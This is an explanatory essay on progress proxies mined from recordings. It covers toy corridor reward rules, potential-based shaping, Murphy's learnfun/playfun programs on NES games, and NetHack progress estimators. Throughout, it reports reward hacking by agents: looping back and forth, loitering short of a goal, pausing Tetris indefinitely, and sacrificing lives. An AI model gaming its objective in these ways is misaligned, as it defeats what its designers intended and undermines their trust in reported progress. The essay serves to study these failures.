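# Progress proxies mined from observation data and the behaviors they induce

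## What a progress proxy is and how it turns into behavior

A progress proxy is a quantity used as a machine's objective because it rises as a task advances in recordings of that task. Writing down exactly what a task requires is hard, and for many tasks nobody has managed it, but recordings of people doing the task may be plentiful. A program can search the recordings for a quantity that rises from beginning to end, then act to increase it. In doing so, the program may also do the task.

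Suppose a program receives a hundred videos of people washing dishes, with no explanation of what the washing is for. In every video, the stack of plates in the drying rack grows. A robot that tries to make the stack grow may well end up washing dishes. It may also put dirty plates straight into the rack, which makes the stack grow faster. The reading on the water meter and the time on the kitchen clock also rise in the videos. A robot that tried to increase the meter reading would leave the tap running.

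The videos in this example are *observation data*, which can be recordings of a task in progress (such as demonstrations, game logs, video or memory dumps) or the stream an agent observes as it acts. *Intent* is what the people who supplied the data or set the task wanted, here clean plates. The stack, the meter and the clock are *monotone variables*, quantities that never or almost never fall during a recording. A monotone variable becomes a progress proxy once somebody makes it the objective. If no single variable is adequate, a *progress estimator* can take its place. This is a learned model that maps observations to a number for how far the task has advanced. The progress scores that robots learn from video are an example.

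A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and *reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward.

### Extraction and optimization

Turning videos into robot behavior takes two steps. Extraction turns the observation data into a number, the progress proxy, and optimization turns that number into behavior. Either step can fail while the other works.

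Extraction fails when it picks a quantity that only happened to accompany the task. This failure is hard to spot in recordings of people succeeding, because the quantities that matter rise together with many that don't. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe a family of methods that treat later states in a successful demonstration as closer to completion. This assumption is usually reasonable for the demonstration itself. But Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that such labels equate achievement with elapsed time. The labels therefore don't separately mark motion that achieves nothing or a result that the robot reaches and then loses.

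Some extraction errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true value plus a constant. The proxy is wrong everywhere but still ranks every output correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring finished output still selects the best one. But if an agent receives a positive constant at every step, it collects more in a longer episode, which gives it an incentive to take longer.

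Optimization fails when the agent raises the proxy's value in a way that nobody in the recordings used and that doesn't accomplish what they were trying to do. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means behavior that raises the measured reward without achieving what people intended, or while damaging it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an example from Amodei and colleagues (2016), in which a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no messes and might close its cameras, or make messes so it can clean them up.

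Some definitions are narrower. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a formal one by Skalse and colleagues, who reserve the term for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. It also connects the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wahi treats a rising proxy score alongside falling task quality as a warning sign but not the whole definition, since an exploit can also raise the score without changing quality. The dirty plates in the rack fit the broad definition even if no plate ends up dirtier than before.

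Even without learning, a system that generates many candidate outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one can select an output that the scorer overrates. Wahi notes that more samples can expose rarer errors. How good a proxy must be therefore depends on how strongly it is optimized. Liang and colleagues make this point about robots, noting that choosing among finished attempts requires only ranking them correctly, while training a policy on the reward pushes it toward cases where motion, time or appearance does not match progress on the task.

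### One corridor, several rules

The rule that converts a progress value into an objective matters as much as the value itself. This is easy to check by hand in a toy case.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of ten cells. At each step it can move forward one cell, move back one cell or wait. It is meant to reach cell ten, where the episode ends. The progress value P is the cell number divided by ten, so it is 0.9 in cell nine. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by 0.99^k. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Because P measures the distance covered exactly, any failure in this example comes from optimizing P, not from extracting it.

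The agent may not need a reward. If it has a simulator, or can save and restore the state of a game, it can try out sequences of actions and then carry out the one that ends with the highest P. Looking one step ahead from cell nine, it moves to cell ten. If it looks five steps ahead, waiting four times and then moving ends at the same P as moving at once, so it needs something other than P to break the tie.

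A search that sums P over the steps of a plan does worse. Looking two steps ahead, it compares finishing now, which scores 1, with waiting once and then finishing, which scores about 1.9. It waits, searches again from the same cell, gets the same result and so never leaves. Search will also find any action that holds off a bad outcome by stopping everything, which is why a program playing Tetris on a Nintendo console paused the game just before it lost.

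Reinforcement learning needs a payment at each step, and there are several ways to derive one from P. Zhang and colleagues distinguish progress models that score a state from models that score the change between two states, and rewards divide along the same line. A *level reward* pays the current value of P at every step. A *difference reward* pays the change in P since an earlier step, here the previous one, and is negative when P falls. A *gains-only reward* pays the change when P rises and ignores it when P falls. From cell nine, the discounted totals come out as follows:

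| Reward | Finish at once | Wait forever | Step back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 90 | 84.97 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Gains-only | 0.1 | 0 | 4.97 |

**Level reward.** Waiting in cell nine gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9/0.01 = 90, while finishing gives a reward of 1 only once. So the agent walks to cell nine and stays there, one step short of the goal. It would prefer to finish only if finishing gave a bonus of more than 89, or if the discount factor were below 0.1, where the agent hardly looks past its next move.

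Designers of hand-written rewards guard against the same trap. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb. A bulb in its socket stays there, so a reward given at every step for this condition would favor standing around until time ran out over finishing the job. The benchmark therefore gives each completion bonus only once.

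**Difference reward.** Under the plain difference, with no discount factor inside it, finishing gives a reward of 0.1 and waiting gives none, so the agent finishes. Over an episode, the rewards (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … add up to the last value minus the first. The agent's own discounting shifts this total slightly, but in the corridor the shift is in the right direction, because a loss now followed by an equal gain later comes out slightly negative. Bushuyeu and colleagues use a difference reward for moving the ladder and the bulbs, and they note that the total reflects where the episode ended, not the best point it reached.

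A sound reward rule does not correct for an unsound proxy, however. Suppose the observation data show a person walking down the corridor at one cell per step, starting from cell one with the clock at one. The cell number and the clock match in every recording, so a program that looks for increasing quantities has no basis for choosing between them. If it picks the clock, the difference reward is 0.1 at every step, wherever the agent stands. Waiting forever is worth 10 and finishing is still worth 0.1, so the agent stays put.

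With a gains-only reward, the agent in cell nine gets no penalty for stepping back to cell eight and earns 0.1 for stepping forward again. Repeating this forever earns a total of 4.97, compared with 0.1 for leaving, so the agent shuttles between the two cells and never finishes.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and illustrates the problem with a short line of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer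 adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn a net reward of 1. With no discounting, enough of these round trips earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a soccer example, in which an agent with a bonus for touching the ball learns to touch it, let go and touch it again. The cleaning robot that makes messes is a similar example, provided that it is rewarded for each mess it removes without being penalized for the ones it makes.

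One fix is to reward only new records. This works in the corridor because stepping back to cell eight and returning to cell nine sets no record and so earns no reward. Bushuyeu and colleagues reward height on the ladder this way, so each new centimeter counts only once. They did not use the rule for carrying bulbs, where a robot could take the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it, and keep nearly all the reward without disposing of it. That risk is smaller on the ladder because a fall ends the episode and carries its own penalty.

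### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's circles raise a general question about which extra rewards one can add to a task without changing what counts as the best behavior. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered it. Their theorem concerns a task that already has a reward, R. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and call it the potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

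F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount: discount times next potential, minus current potential. Any policy that is optimal for R + F is then optimal for R alone, and the reverse also holds. Apart from a positive linear rescaling of the reward, this is the only form that is safe in general. Any other addition can make a worse policy come out on top unless one knows more about the task.

The proof uses the same cancellation as the difference reward, with the discount included so that the terms cancel exactly. Over T steps, the discounted sum of F is γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state), because everything in between cancels. If the episode runs forever, the first term shrinks to zero, as long as the discount is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the episode ends, the theorem requires the potential at the end to be zero. Either way, only −Φ(first state) remains, which the agent cannot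 change. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their order stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for all policies, not just the best ones, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

The theorem requires the potential to be zero at the final state, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts at each transition the potential it added at the previous one, but no transition follows the final state, so any potential added there is never subtracted. A progress estimator trained on successful recordings will tend to give that state its highest value. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns that designers who learn the potential from data must explicitly set it to zero there.

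In the corridor, suppose Φ equals P in cells one to nine and zero in cell ten, and there is no other reward. Under the formula, an agent that waits in cell nine receives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 at each step, for a discounted total of −0.009/0.01 = −0.9. An agent that finishes receives 0.99 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Stepping back and forth forever also totals −0.9, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of the three.

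With a task reward of 1 for reaching cell ten, finishing at once is worth 0.1, finishing after one idle step is worth 0.09, and waiting forever is still worth −0.9. The preference for finishing sooner comes entirely from the task reward. If reaching cell ten instead carried a fine of 1, the best policy would be to stay out of it, however steadily P rises along the way. The theorem guarantees only that a ranking supplied by some other reward is preserved, so it gives no guidance when the progress proxy is the only reward.

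The tie in the corridor is one case of a more general result. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) finds that when a task gives reward only for reaching a goal and the potential is zero at the end of the episode, all finite attempts that miss the goal receive the same return from a given start. *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that the potential also can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one, because it must have the same value at every ending. If cell nine had a trapdoor that ended the episode, the return for falling through it would also be −0.9.

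Shaping speeds up learning by moving information about distant rewards closer to the present. Klassen describes the ideal potential as the total reward that an optimal agent could still collect from each state. With that potential, even a very short-sighted learner would choose well. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses the theorem as intended, adding discounted differences in predicted progress to an environment reward for completing the task and setting the potential to zero in terminal states.

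The plain difference reward got the agent to cell ten without any other reward because it breaks the condition on P at the end of the episode. P is still 1 when the episode ends, and that value is never subtracted. If P were set to zero in cell ten, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.9 for finishing and none for waiting, so it would wait again. The value left at the end therefore acts as a task reward whose size the proxy determines. *ProCredit* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, deliberately keeps this value and adds the undiscounted change in progress to a reward for the final outcome. Successful attempts still rank above every failed one, and progress affects only the order among attempts with the same outcome.

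Robotics papers use progress rewards both with and without a separate task reward. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) learns from video to predict temporal distance, the number of time steps between two observations in the same recording, and adds the resulting reward to a separate success signal. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses learned progress as the potential and cites the theorem as a guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but its training loop collects experience with the shaping term alone. The guarantee is empty in that case, because R is zero everywhere and every policy is already optimal. Whatever makes the robot favor one policy over another must come from something the theorem doesn't cover, for instance a potential that is still nonzero when an episode is cut short.

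## Nintendo games: objectives learned from a recording of memory

The program that paused Tetris just before losing was a search program with no reward and no trained policy. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes its two parts, both for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a game console from the 1980s. *Learnfun* reads a recording of someone playing and picks out numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise. *Playfun* then searches for button presses that make those numbers rise further.

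The paper came out on April 1, 2013, in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013*. Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* notes that SIGBOVIK is an annual conference known for spoof research, but Murphy states that this work is real, and he released the code. He also describes every game he tried, including those where the program did very badly, which makes the paper more useful as evidence than if he had reported only the successes.

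An NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games store important facts at fixed places in this memory. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and another the current level. Learnfun reads all 2,048 bytes at each frame, about 60 times a second, and does not use the picture or the sound. It has no information about what each byte means, and assumes only that winning always consists of some value going up.

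### Orderings over bytes

A single byte is often a poor measure of progress because it can fall while the player advances. In Super Mario Bros., the level after 1-4 is 2-1, so the level byte falls from 4 to 1 as the player reaches a new world. The pair (world, level) never falls under an ordering that compares worlds first and levels only when the worlds tie. This is a *lexicographic ordering*, which dictionaries also use to sort words, and learnfun searches for lists of bytes that behave like the world-level pair.

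To compare two memories under such a list, find the first byte on it where they differ. The memory with the larger number there is the larger one. Murphy then defines three properties:

- An ordering is *valid* if no memory in the recording is larger than the one after it.
- A valid ordering is *tight* if every byte on the list settles at least one comparison, meaning that it rises between two neighboring frames while all the bytes ahead of it tie. This keeps out bytes that never change.
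- A tight valid ordering is *maximal* if no other byte can go on the end of the list and leave it tight and valid.

The algorithm builds such a list one byte at a time:

1. Start with an empty list. At this point every pair of neighboring frames ties.
2. Look only at the pairs that still tie. Find the bytes that fall in none of them and rise in at least one.
3. If there are no such bytes, stop. Otherwise choose one at random, put it on the end of the list and return to step 2.

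A byte can decrease when an earlier byte in the ordering has increased, so the level byte can come after the world byte even though the level number resets at the start of each world.

### Four frames by hand

A recording might cover three bytes of memory, A, B and C, over four frames. A could be the level, B the position within the level and C a frame counter.

| Byte | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
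|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

B can't go first in the list, because it falls from 4 to 1 between frames 2 and 3. A and C both can. Suppose the program picks A. Frames 1 and 2 still tie, as do frames 3 and 4, and B rises in both pairs, so B can follow A. No frames tie after that, and the program stops. "A then B" is valid, tight and maximal. The program could also have put C after A and stopped there.

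If the program happens to pick the frame counter, C, first, the search ends immediately. C rises at every frame, so neighboring frames never tie and no other byte is needed to order them. C alone is therefore maximal, and the program excludes every other byte, including the two that describe the game.

If each choice is equally likely, the program returns C alone half the time, "A then C" a quarter of the time and "A then B" a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the orderings it returns contain C, the counter. All three lists put the four recorded frames in the same order, just as the clock and the cell number did in the corridor.

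The differences appear only when the game reaches a state that the player never recorded. Suppose playfun takes over after frame 4 and has one frame in which to act. The simplest scoring rule that Murphy mentions counts the orderings that rise, giving each its weight. With one copy of each ordering and equal weights, the options look like this:

| What happens next | A, B, C | A then B | A then C | C alone | Orderings that rise |
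|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario advances | 2, 3, 14 | rises | rises | rises | 3 |
| Mario waits | 2, 2, 14 | ties | rises | rises | 2 |
| Mario dies and restarts the level | 2, 1, 14 | falls | rises | rises | 2 |
| The game starts over | 1, 3, 14 | falls | falls | rises | 1 |

The rule ranks advancing first, so the counter does no harm while Mario can still move forward. But dying scores just as well as waiting, and waiting scores better than starting over. A program following this rule would be careless with lives and would stall to avoid losing the whole game. Murphy's games contain examples of both behaviors, though playfun's actual scoring is more complex.

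A one-byte counter that ticks every frame returns to 0 after 255, so it falls every 4.3 seconds and can't be a valid objective by itself over a longer recording. If a second, high byte goes up by one each time the low byte wraps, the ordering "high, then low" covers 65,536 frames, or about 18 minutes, without a fall. Murphy wanted this property so that learnfun could follow scores too large for one byte, but it works equally well for clocks.

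### Slices and weights

Murphy's recording of Super Mario Bros. was 4,000 frames long, a little over a minute of play. One ordering that learnfun derived from the whole recording listed 43 bytes, and its value never fell. It was still a poor objective because it stayed flat for long stretches, and its smooth climbs came during the changes between levels, when the game ignores the controller. Murphy thought those bytes were probably timers.

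Requiring that a value never fall also excludes some useful bytes. Mario's horizontal position is a good measure of progress, but it falls whenever he steps back to get around something. Learnfun therefore runs the algorithm many times on different slices of the recording. It derives 50 orderings from the full recording after the first button press, and three from each tenth of it to catch stretches with unusual objectives, such as a swimming level. It derives more from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart, using ten starting frames for each spacing.

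Spacing the frames out hides small retreats. If Mario backs up for half a second, frames taken 100 apart will usually show only that he ended up farther right. Murphy judged from his graphs that the orderings learned from these spaced frames were the best, although they were noisy from one frame to the next. Orderings learned from single tenths of the recording rose locally but often fell sharply elsewhere, and many dropped to zero around frame 3,100, where Mario entered level 1-2.

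An ordering that is valid on its own slice may thus do badly on the rest of the recording, so learnfun gives each one a weight. It lists all the distinct values the ordering took during the recording and sorts them from smallest to largest. Each frame then gets a *value fraction*, its place in the sorted list, counted from zero, divided by the length of the list. The weight is

w = VF(last frame) − VF(first frame),

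and learnfun sets negative weights to zero. Murphy first wrote this as a sum of the changes from frame to frame, which cancels like the difference reward in the corridor.

The code mistakenly began the sum one frame too early and treated the value fraction of that nonexistent frame as zero. The first real frame then counted as a rise from zero, so the weight was VF(last frame) instead of VF(last frame) − VF(first frame). An ordering that fell from 0.9 to 0.5 should have had a weight of −0.4, which the method replaces with zero, but it received 0.5. Murphy noticed the error while writing up the method, after spending much of his time tuning the search, and he calls the result of fixing it "a huge breakthrough in the quality of the output".

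Even the corrected weight doesn't distinguish a clock from a measure of achievement. In the four-frame example, all three orderings have value fractions of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so each gets a weight of 0.75. Murphy describes the ideal objective as one that starts at its minimum, ends at its maximum and rises steadily in between, which a clock does better than any player.

In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a 2013 discussion on TASVideos, a site for people who build optimized game runs with emulators, the user Patashu suggested that the program could detect variables that rise whatever happens and gradually reduce their weight. Patashu then pointed out that such a counter might stop while the character is dying, which would make it informative about how the game is going. The recording may contain few deaths or none, in which case learnfun could not learn this.

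### The search for button presses

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same state always give the same result. It can also save a state and return to it, which is the "time travel" in the paper's full title.

Murphy first tried testing all 256 combinations of the eight buttons at every frame and keeping the best. At most, this made Mario twitch in place, because one frame of input rarely changes anything in the next frame. A high jump, for example, requires holding the button for 40 to 50 frames. So Murphy cut the player's recorded inputs into chunks of ten frames, or a sixth of a second, and called them *motifs*. Playfun builds its moves from motifs and uses common ones more often. The recording therefore supplies most of Playfun's actions as well as its objective.

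Motifs alone did not keep Mario alive. Once he is too close to an enemy or halfway through a jump that is too short, no input can save him. His death also doesn't register immediately, because the memory changes little until the game returns him to a checkpoint. An early version judged each state by the worst of several random continuations. Mario then jumped cleanly over enemies but hesitated in front of medium-sized pits. Using only the worst continuation would also have let him stand at the start of the level until time ran out, so Murphy added the best continuation to the score.

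The version behind the published results keeps 40 *futures*, which are planned sequences of inputs. Each has a target length between 50 and 800 frames, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds. One round goes as follows:

1. Playfun cuts the first ten frames off each future and treats them as candidates for the next move. If some are duplicates, random motifs fill the gaps.
2. It plays each candidate in the emulator, then plays all 40 futures from the state that results.
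3. It scores the candidate by the futures in which the objectives go up. Bad futures don't count against the candidate, since playfun is free not to follow them.
4. It scores each future by adding up how it did after all the candidates, good and bad.
5. It commits to the best candidate, throws out the five worst futures, replaces seven more with altered copies of the best one and extends the rest to their target lengths.

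With 40 candidates and 40 futures, a round can involve 1,600 simulated continuations to produce a sixth of a second of play. On a high-end desktop computer of the time, generating about 16 seconds of play took an hour.

Murphy sometimes saw the motif "press no buttons" take over, even when the game was not close to lost, until all 40 futures consisted of waiting. Waiting improved some of the objectives because internal frame counters and the music cursor, which marks the current position in the soundtrack, kept moving. He limited the motif weights and kept a few futures completely random, but he left these clocks in the objectives.

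### What happened in each game

Murphy tuned the programs on Super Mario Bros. and ran them with the same settings on six other games. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, written for a talk later that year, Murphy wrote that the method worked on dozens of games without modification, but called some of the new results "hilariously bad".

**Super Mario Bros.** Mario gets through level 1-1 every time. In one scene he bounces off an enemy and rises into the feet of a second one. This ought to kill him, but he has just passed the top of his jump, and the game counts any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downward. The extra bounce carries him to a platform he would otherwise have missed. The program found this bug without being taught it, and the player who made the recording hadn't used it. The bug helps Mario get farther through the level, which is what the player wanted, so using it isn't reward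 hacking in the sense used here.

Level 1-2 was much harder. Enemies come out from under a low overhang, and above them is a dead-end ledge with four coins. Coins add to the score, and the score is part of many orderings, so Mario jumped up to collect them. To continue, he had to turn around and drop back toward the enemies, but he jumped against the wall until time ran out. A bug in the game let the screen scroll slightly as he jumped, and these small scrolls, together with the frame counter and music cursor, made the dead end look like steady progress.

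Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of processor time on this part of the level. He added a backtracking step that went back several hundred frames and tried altered versions of what Mario had done, such as swapping left and right or removing some button presses. Mario still didn't get off the ledge. In the last run before the weighting fix, Mario took the coins, ran out of time, lost all his lives, started the game over, and arrived at the same place again. After the fix, he took the coins, jumped down almost immediately, and finished the level on the first attempt and on each of the few later attempts, about three in all. The work on optimization had not made up for an error in extraction, and Murphy came to think that a simpler search might be enough if the orderings were better.

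Mario then jumped into the first pit of level 1-3. Murphy believes this was the best future playfun had found. Dying there sets Mario back one screen, the number of lives wasn't in the objective, and the other futures were probably struggling to get anywhere. The method assumes that winning means numbers go up, so it has no obvious place for lives, which a player mainly needs to keep from falling.

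**Adventure Island** is another game about running to the right, and the program played it about as well as Mario. It cleared several levels, let the hero's health drop almost to nothing before becoming careful with it, and sometimes jumped into holes.

**Pac-Man.** The score is a sound objective for this game, which has no time limit. Pac-Man evades ghosts precisely, at one point ducking twice into a narrow gap between two of them. He dies on the first level with 13 dots left. By then he was so far from the remaining dots that none of the 40 futures reached one, which left the search without a target. Murphy thinks a good planner could probably solve the game with the score alone, which would make this a failure of optimization.

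In *The Karate Kid*, a fighter wins by reducing the opponent's health, but learnfun can use only bytes that go up, so it cannot use the most useful number in the game. Playfun still reached the last of four opponents, although Murphy's recording covered only the first two. In one exchange both fighters' health hit zero together, and the game awards ties to its own character. Murphy suggests letting each byte in an ordering have its own direction, but he worries about overfitting, since most short recordings would then fit some ordering. Countdown timers would also qualify as objectives.

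**Color a Dinosaur.** The player colors in pictures and can't win or lose. The program colored two dinosaurs more or less at random.

**Bubble Bobble.** Two small dinosaurs trap monsters in bubbles and burst them, one screen at a time. Murphy was surprised that the method worked here, because the game has no single direction to run in and few small rewards along the way. The program cleared more levels than he had in the recording. It wasted its early lives, since a dead dinosaur quickly reappears in the corner and dying therefore looks like a fast way to move.

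On its last life, Playfun began to play carefully. When its position was bad, it pressed start and left the game paused for about a thousand frames. The program has to commit to ten frames of input every round and can't take longer to choose them. Pausing gets around this limit because the monsters stand still while the program replaces bad futures with new ones. After about a hundred rounds, it found a good future, unpaused the game and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy stopped the run on level 5, partly because the program paused so much.

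**Tetris.** The program spent the first several seconds going in and out of the menus. Then it stacked the pieces badly, worse than random placement by Murphy's account, and completed no lines. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

### Did the program pause to avoid losing?

Murphy ended his account of Tetris with a line adapted from the film *WarGames*, that the only winning move is not to play, and the story has circulated ever since. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a widely used list of reward hacking cases, describes the algorithm as pausing Tetris indefinitely "to avoid losing". In *NES-game playing AI*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter jokingly called the ending "wireheading", a term for an agent that tampers with its own reward signal. The term doesn't fit, because Playfun only pressed an ordinary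 button and didn't change its objective.

"To avoid losing" describes the result accurately but gives the program an aim it didn't have. Learnfun has no representation of losing, only bytes that rose in a recording. The same code threw Mario into a pit and sacrificed lives in Bubble Bobble to get across the screen, which a program trying to avoid losing would not have done. The list also has an entry for those deaths. The program found the pause while simulating what to do next, rather than learning it over many games as a reinforcement learning agent might.

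Four things may have contributed, and Murphy's evidence for them varies a good deal.

The best-supported example of a habit carried over from the recording is pressing the start button. Playfun takes its motifs from the player's recording, and Murphy had to press start to get through the menus. He reports that the second of the two presses needed to enter Bubble Bobble was among that game's motifs, and he infers the same for Tetris because the program went in and out of the menus. Start advances a menu but pauses the game during play. A motif records the press without the situation, so the program could also press start in the middle of a game. This explains how the program was able to pause, but not why it chose pausing over other inputs.

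Murphy guesses that the program was drawn to the points for placing pieces, and he marks the guess with "may" and "probably". Tetris gives a few points for each piece that lands, so dropping pieces quickly could look like progress. His graph gives this some support, because several of the learned objectives jump at moments he believes are landings, which suggests that they include the score. A commenter in the LessWrong thread added that the search didn't look far enough ahead to discover that completed lines earn more. This would all explain why the stack got so high, but not why the program paused the game. The points would even be a slight reason not to pause, since a paused game places no pieces.

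The third contributor is the drop in the objectives after a defeat. In the code, playfun simulates up to 800 frames ahead. Murphy explains that the futures must outlast the delay between a death and the restart, or the program can't avoid dying. He is more tentative about Tetris, writing that the play improved slightly near the end, "probably as the end of the game becomes visible" in some futures. The same drop is a natural explanation for the pause, and he explains it that way in his caption to the final picture, but he doesn't report how the paused and unpaused futures scored.

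Murphy says that paused states in Bubble Bobble "probably look like modest progress" because bytes such as the music cursor still advance. For Tetris, he reports only that some objectives appear to be frame counters. He doesn't say whether any of them kept running while the game was paused.

In the four-frame example, if counter C keeps running during a pause, two orderings rise, so pausing scores the same as waiting and beats starting over, where only one rises. If C stops too, no ordering rises and pausing scores zero, which is worse than starting over. Under that simple rule, pausing beats starting over only if some byte in the objective keeps changing. But counters also run during normal play, so pausing can beat playing on only if playing on pushes other bytes down. The choice to pause would then depend on both the running counters and the drop in other bytes, as well as on the start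 button, which makes pausing possible, and the bad stacking that brings the game to that point. This reconstruction is plausible, but Murphy didn't test it.

The tests would be simple because the emulator is deterministic and the code is public. One could remove start from the motifs, remove from the orderings every byte that changes while Tetris is paused, or shorten the futures until they no longer reach the end of the game. Murphy didn't like simply banning the start button. He proposed letting playfun skip a turn, so that it could keep searching without entering any input. With that change, the pauses in Bubble Bobble should mostly disappear if they serve only to gain search time. The extra time might not help in Tetris because, as another LessWrong commenter pointed out, the program was trapped there and no amount of searching would have found a good move.

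## NetHack: progress learned from records of human play

Murphy's programs learned from about a minute of one person's play and could use only numbers the console already stored. With more recordings, researchers can train a progress estimator instead. One public server for NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has recorded about seven million sessions.

NetHack draws its world in text characters. The player, shown as an @ sign, explores a dungeon, fights monsters, gathers equipment and looks for stairs leading down. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a character who dies can't come back. To win, which players call *ascending*, the player must take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back to the top, and then cross several other worlds to offer it at the right altar (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026, *Beating the frontier on NetHack*).

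In 2020, Meta AI published the NetHack Learning Environment, which lets programs play the game. The company's researchers thought winning was out of reach for the foreseeable future, so they defined seven smaller tasks, such as going down stairs and keeping a pet alive.

### Why the score is a poor guide

Another task is to maximize the in-game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, picks up gold, identifies items or reaches a deeper level. But the score has little to do with winning. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) notes that winning players finish with anywhere from a few hundred thousand points to several million.

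*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a 2026 blog post, explains how an agent can go wrong by pursuing the score. Monsters keep appearing on every level, including the easy ones, so many agents stay near the top of the dungeon and kill whatever turns up. They can earn unlimited points this way, so an agent that maximized its score perfectly would never finish the game. Human players, by contrast, often kill as little as they can, because a character with a low experience level is less likely to meet powerful monsters later.

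Score-trained agents can also err by going too deep. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that their score-trained agents hurried down the stairs for the points and gold on each new level, before they were strong enough to survive there. The two accounts are compatible because the score rewards both killing and descending, whether or not the character is any closer to winning.

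### Explore Like Experts

Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning About Progress From Experts*, looked for a better signal in recordings of strong players. Their method, Explore Like Experts (ELE), is based on the idea that experts tend to make progress as they play, so a screen that looks like it comes from later in an expert's game probably shows more progress.

They took pairs of screens from the same recording and trained a neural network to predict the temporal distance between them. For screens at steps i and j, the target is

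y = sgn(j − i) · log(1 + |j − i|),

where sgn is +1 if the second screen came later and −1 if it came earlier. The pairs lay up to 10,000 steps apart. The logarithm squeezes these distances into a narrow range, so eight steps become about 2.2 and 10,000 steps about 9.2. Otherwise the longest distances would dominate the training error.

Bruce and colleagues then froze the network and used it to train an agent. At every step, the network compares the current screen with the one from eight steps ago. A formula converts its output f back into steps, as sgn(f) · (e^|f| − 1). (The paper prints a plus sign before the 1, but the algebra requires a minus.) The agent receives

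task reward + 0.01 × estimated steps of progress.

This is a difference reward, but unlike the corridor's reward, its estimates aren't guaranteed to cancel out when the agent goes in a circle, because the ELE network evaluates each pair of screens separately.

The large task reward limits the damage. In most of the tasks, the agent receives 1,000 for reaching a goal, which also ends the episode. With the discount factor that Bruce and colleagues used, 0.997, delaying the goal by one step reduces the value of that reward by 3, while an agent that appears to progress at the experts' pace earns only about 0.08 per step from the network. The agent therefore gains nothing by loitering just short of the goal, the way the corridor agent did under a level reward.

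### Recordings, tasks and results

The seven million sessions include many by beginners and some by badly written bots. Bruce and colleagues kept only those of the ten best players, ranked by a measure from the NetHack community. The measure gives one point for a player's first win with a given type of character, half a point for the second, a third for the next and so on, which favors players who can win with many types. After removing very short sessions and those with unusual screen layouts, they had 16,478 sessions with about 184 million transitions between screens.

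The recordings contain no button presses and no rewards, so an agent can't simply copy the players' actions. The players were also trying to win the game, not to complete the researchers' tasks. There were seven of these:

- **Score** pays the change in the game's score.
- **Scout** pays 1 for each newly seen square of the dungeon.
- **Depth 2** and **Depth 4** pay 1,000 for reaching that dungeon level.
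- **Exp Level 2** and **Exp Level 4** pay 1,000 for reaching that experience level, which means killing enough monsters.
- **Oracle** pays 1,000 for standing next to the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down.

Agents could use all 121 of the game's commands and started each episode as a random type of character. In the tasks with a reward of 1,000, an agent gets no task reward until it succeeds, and random play rarely succeeds.

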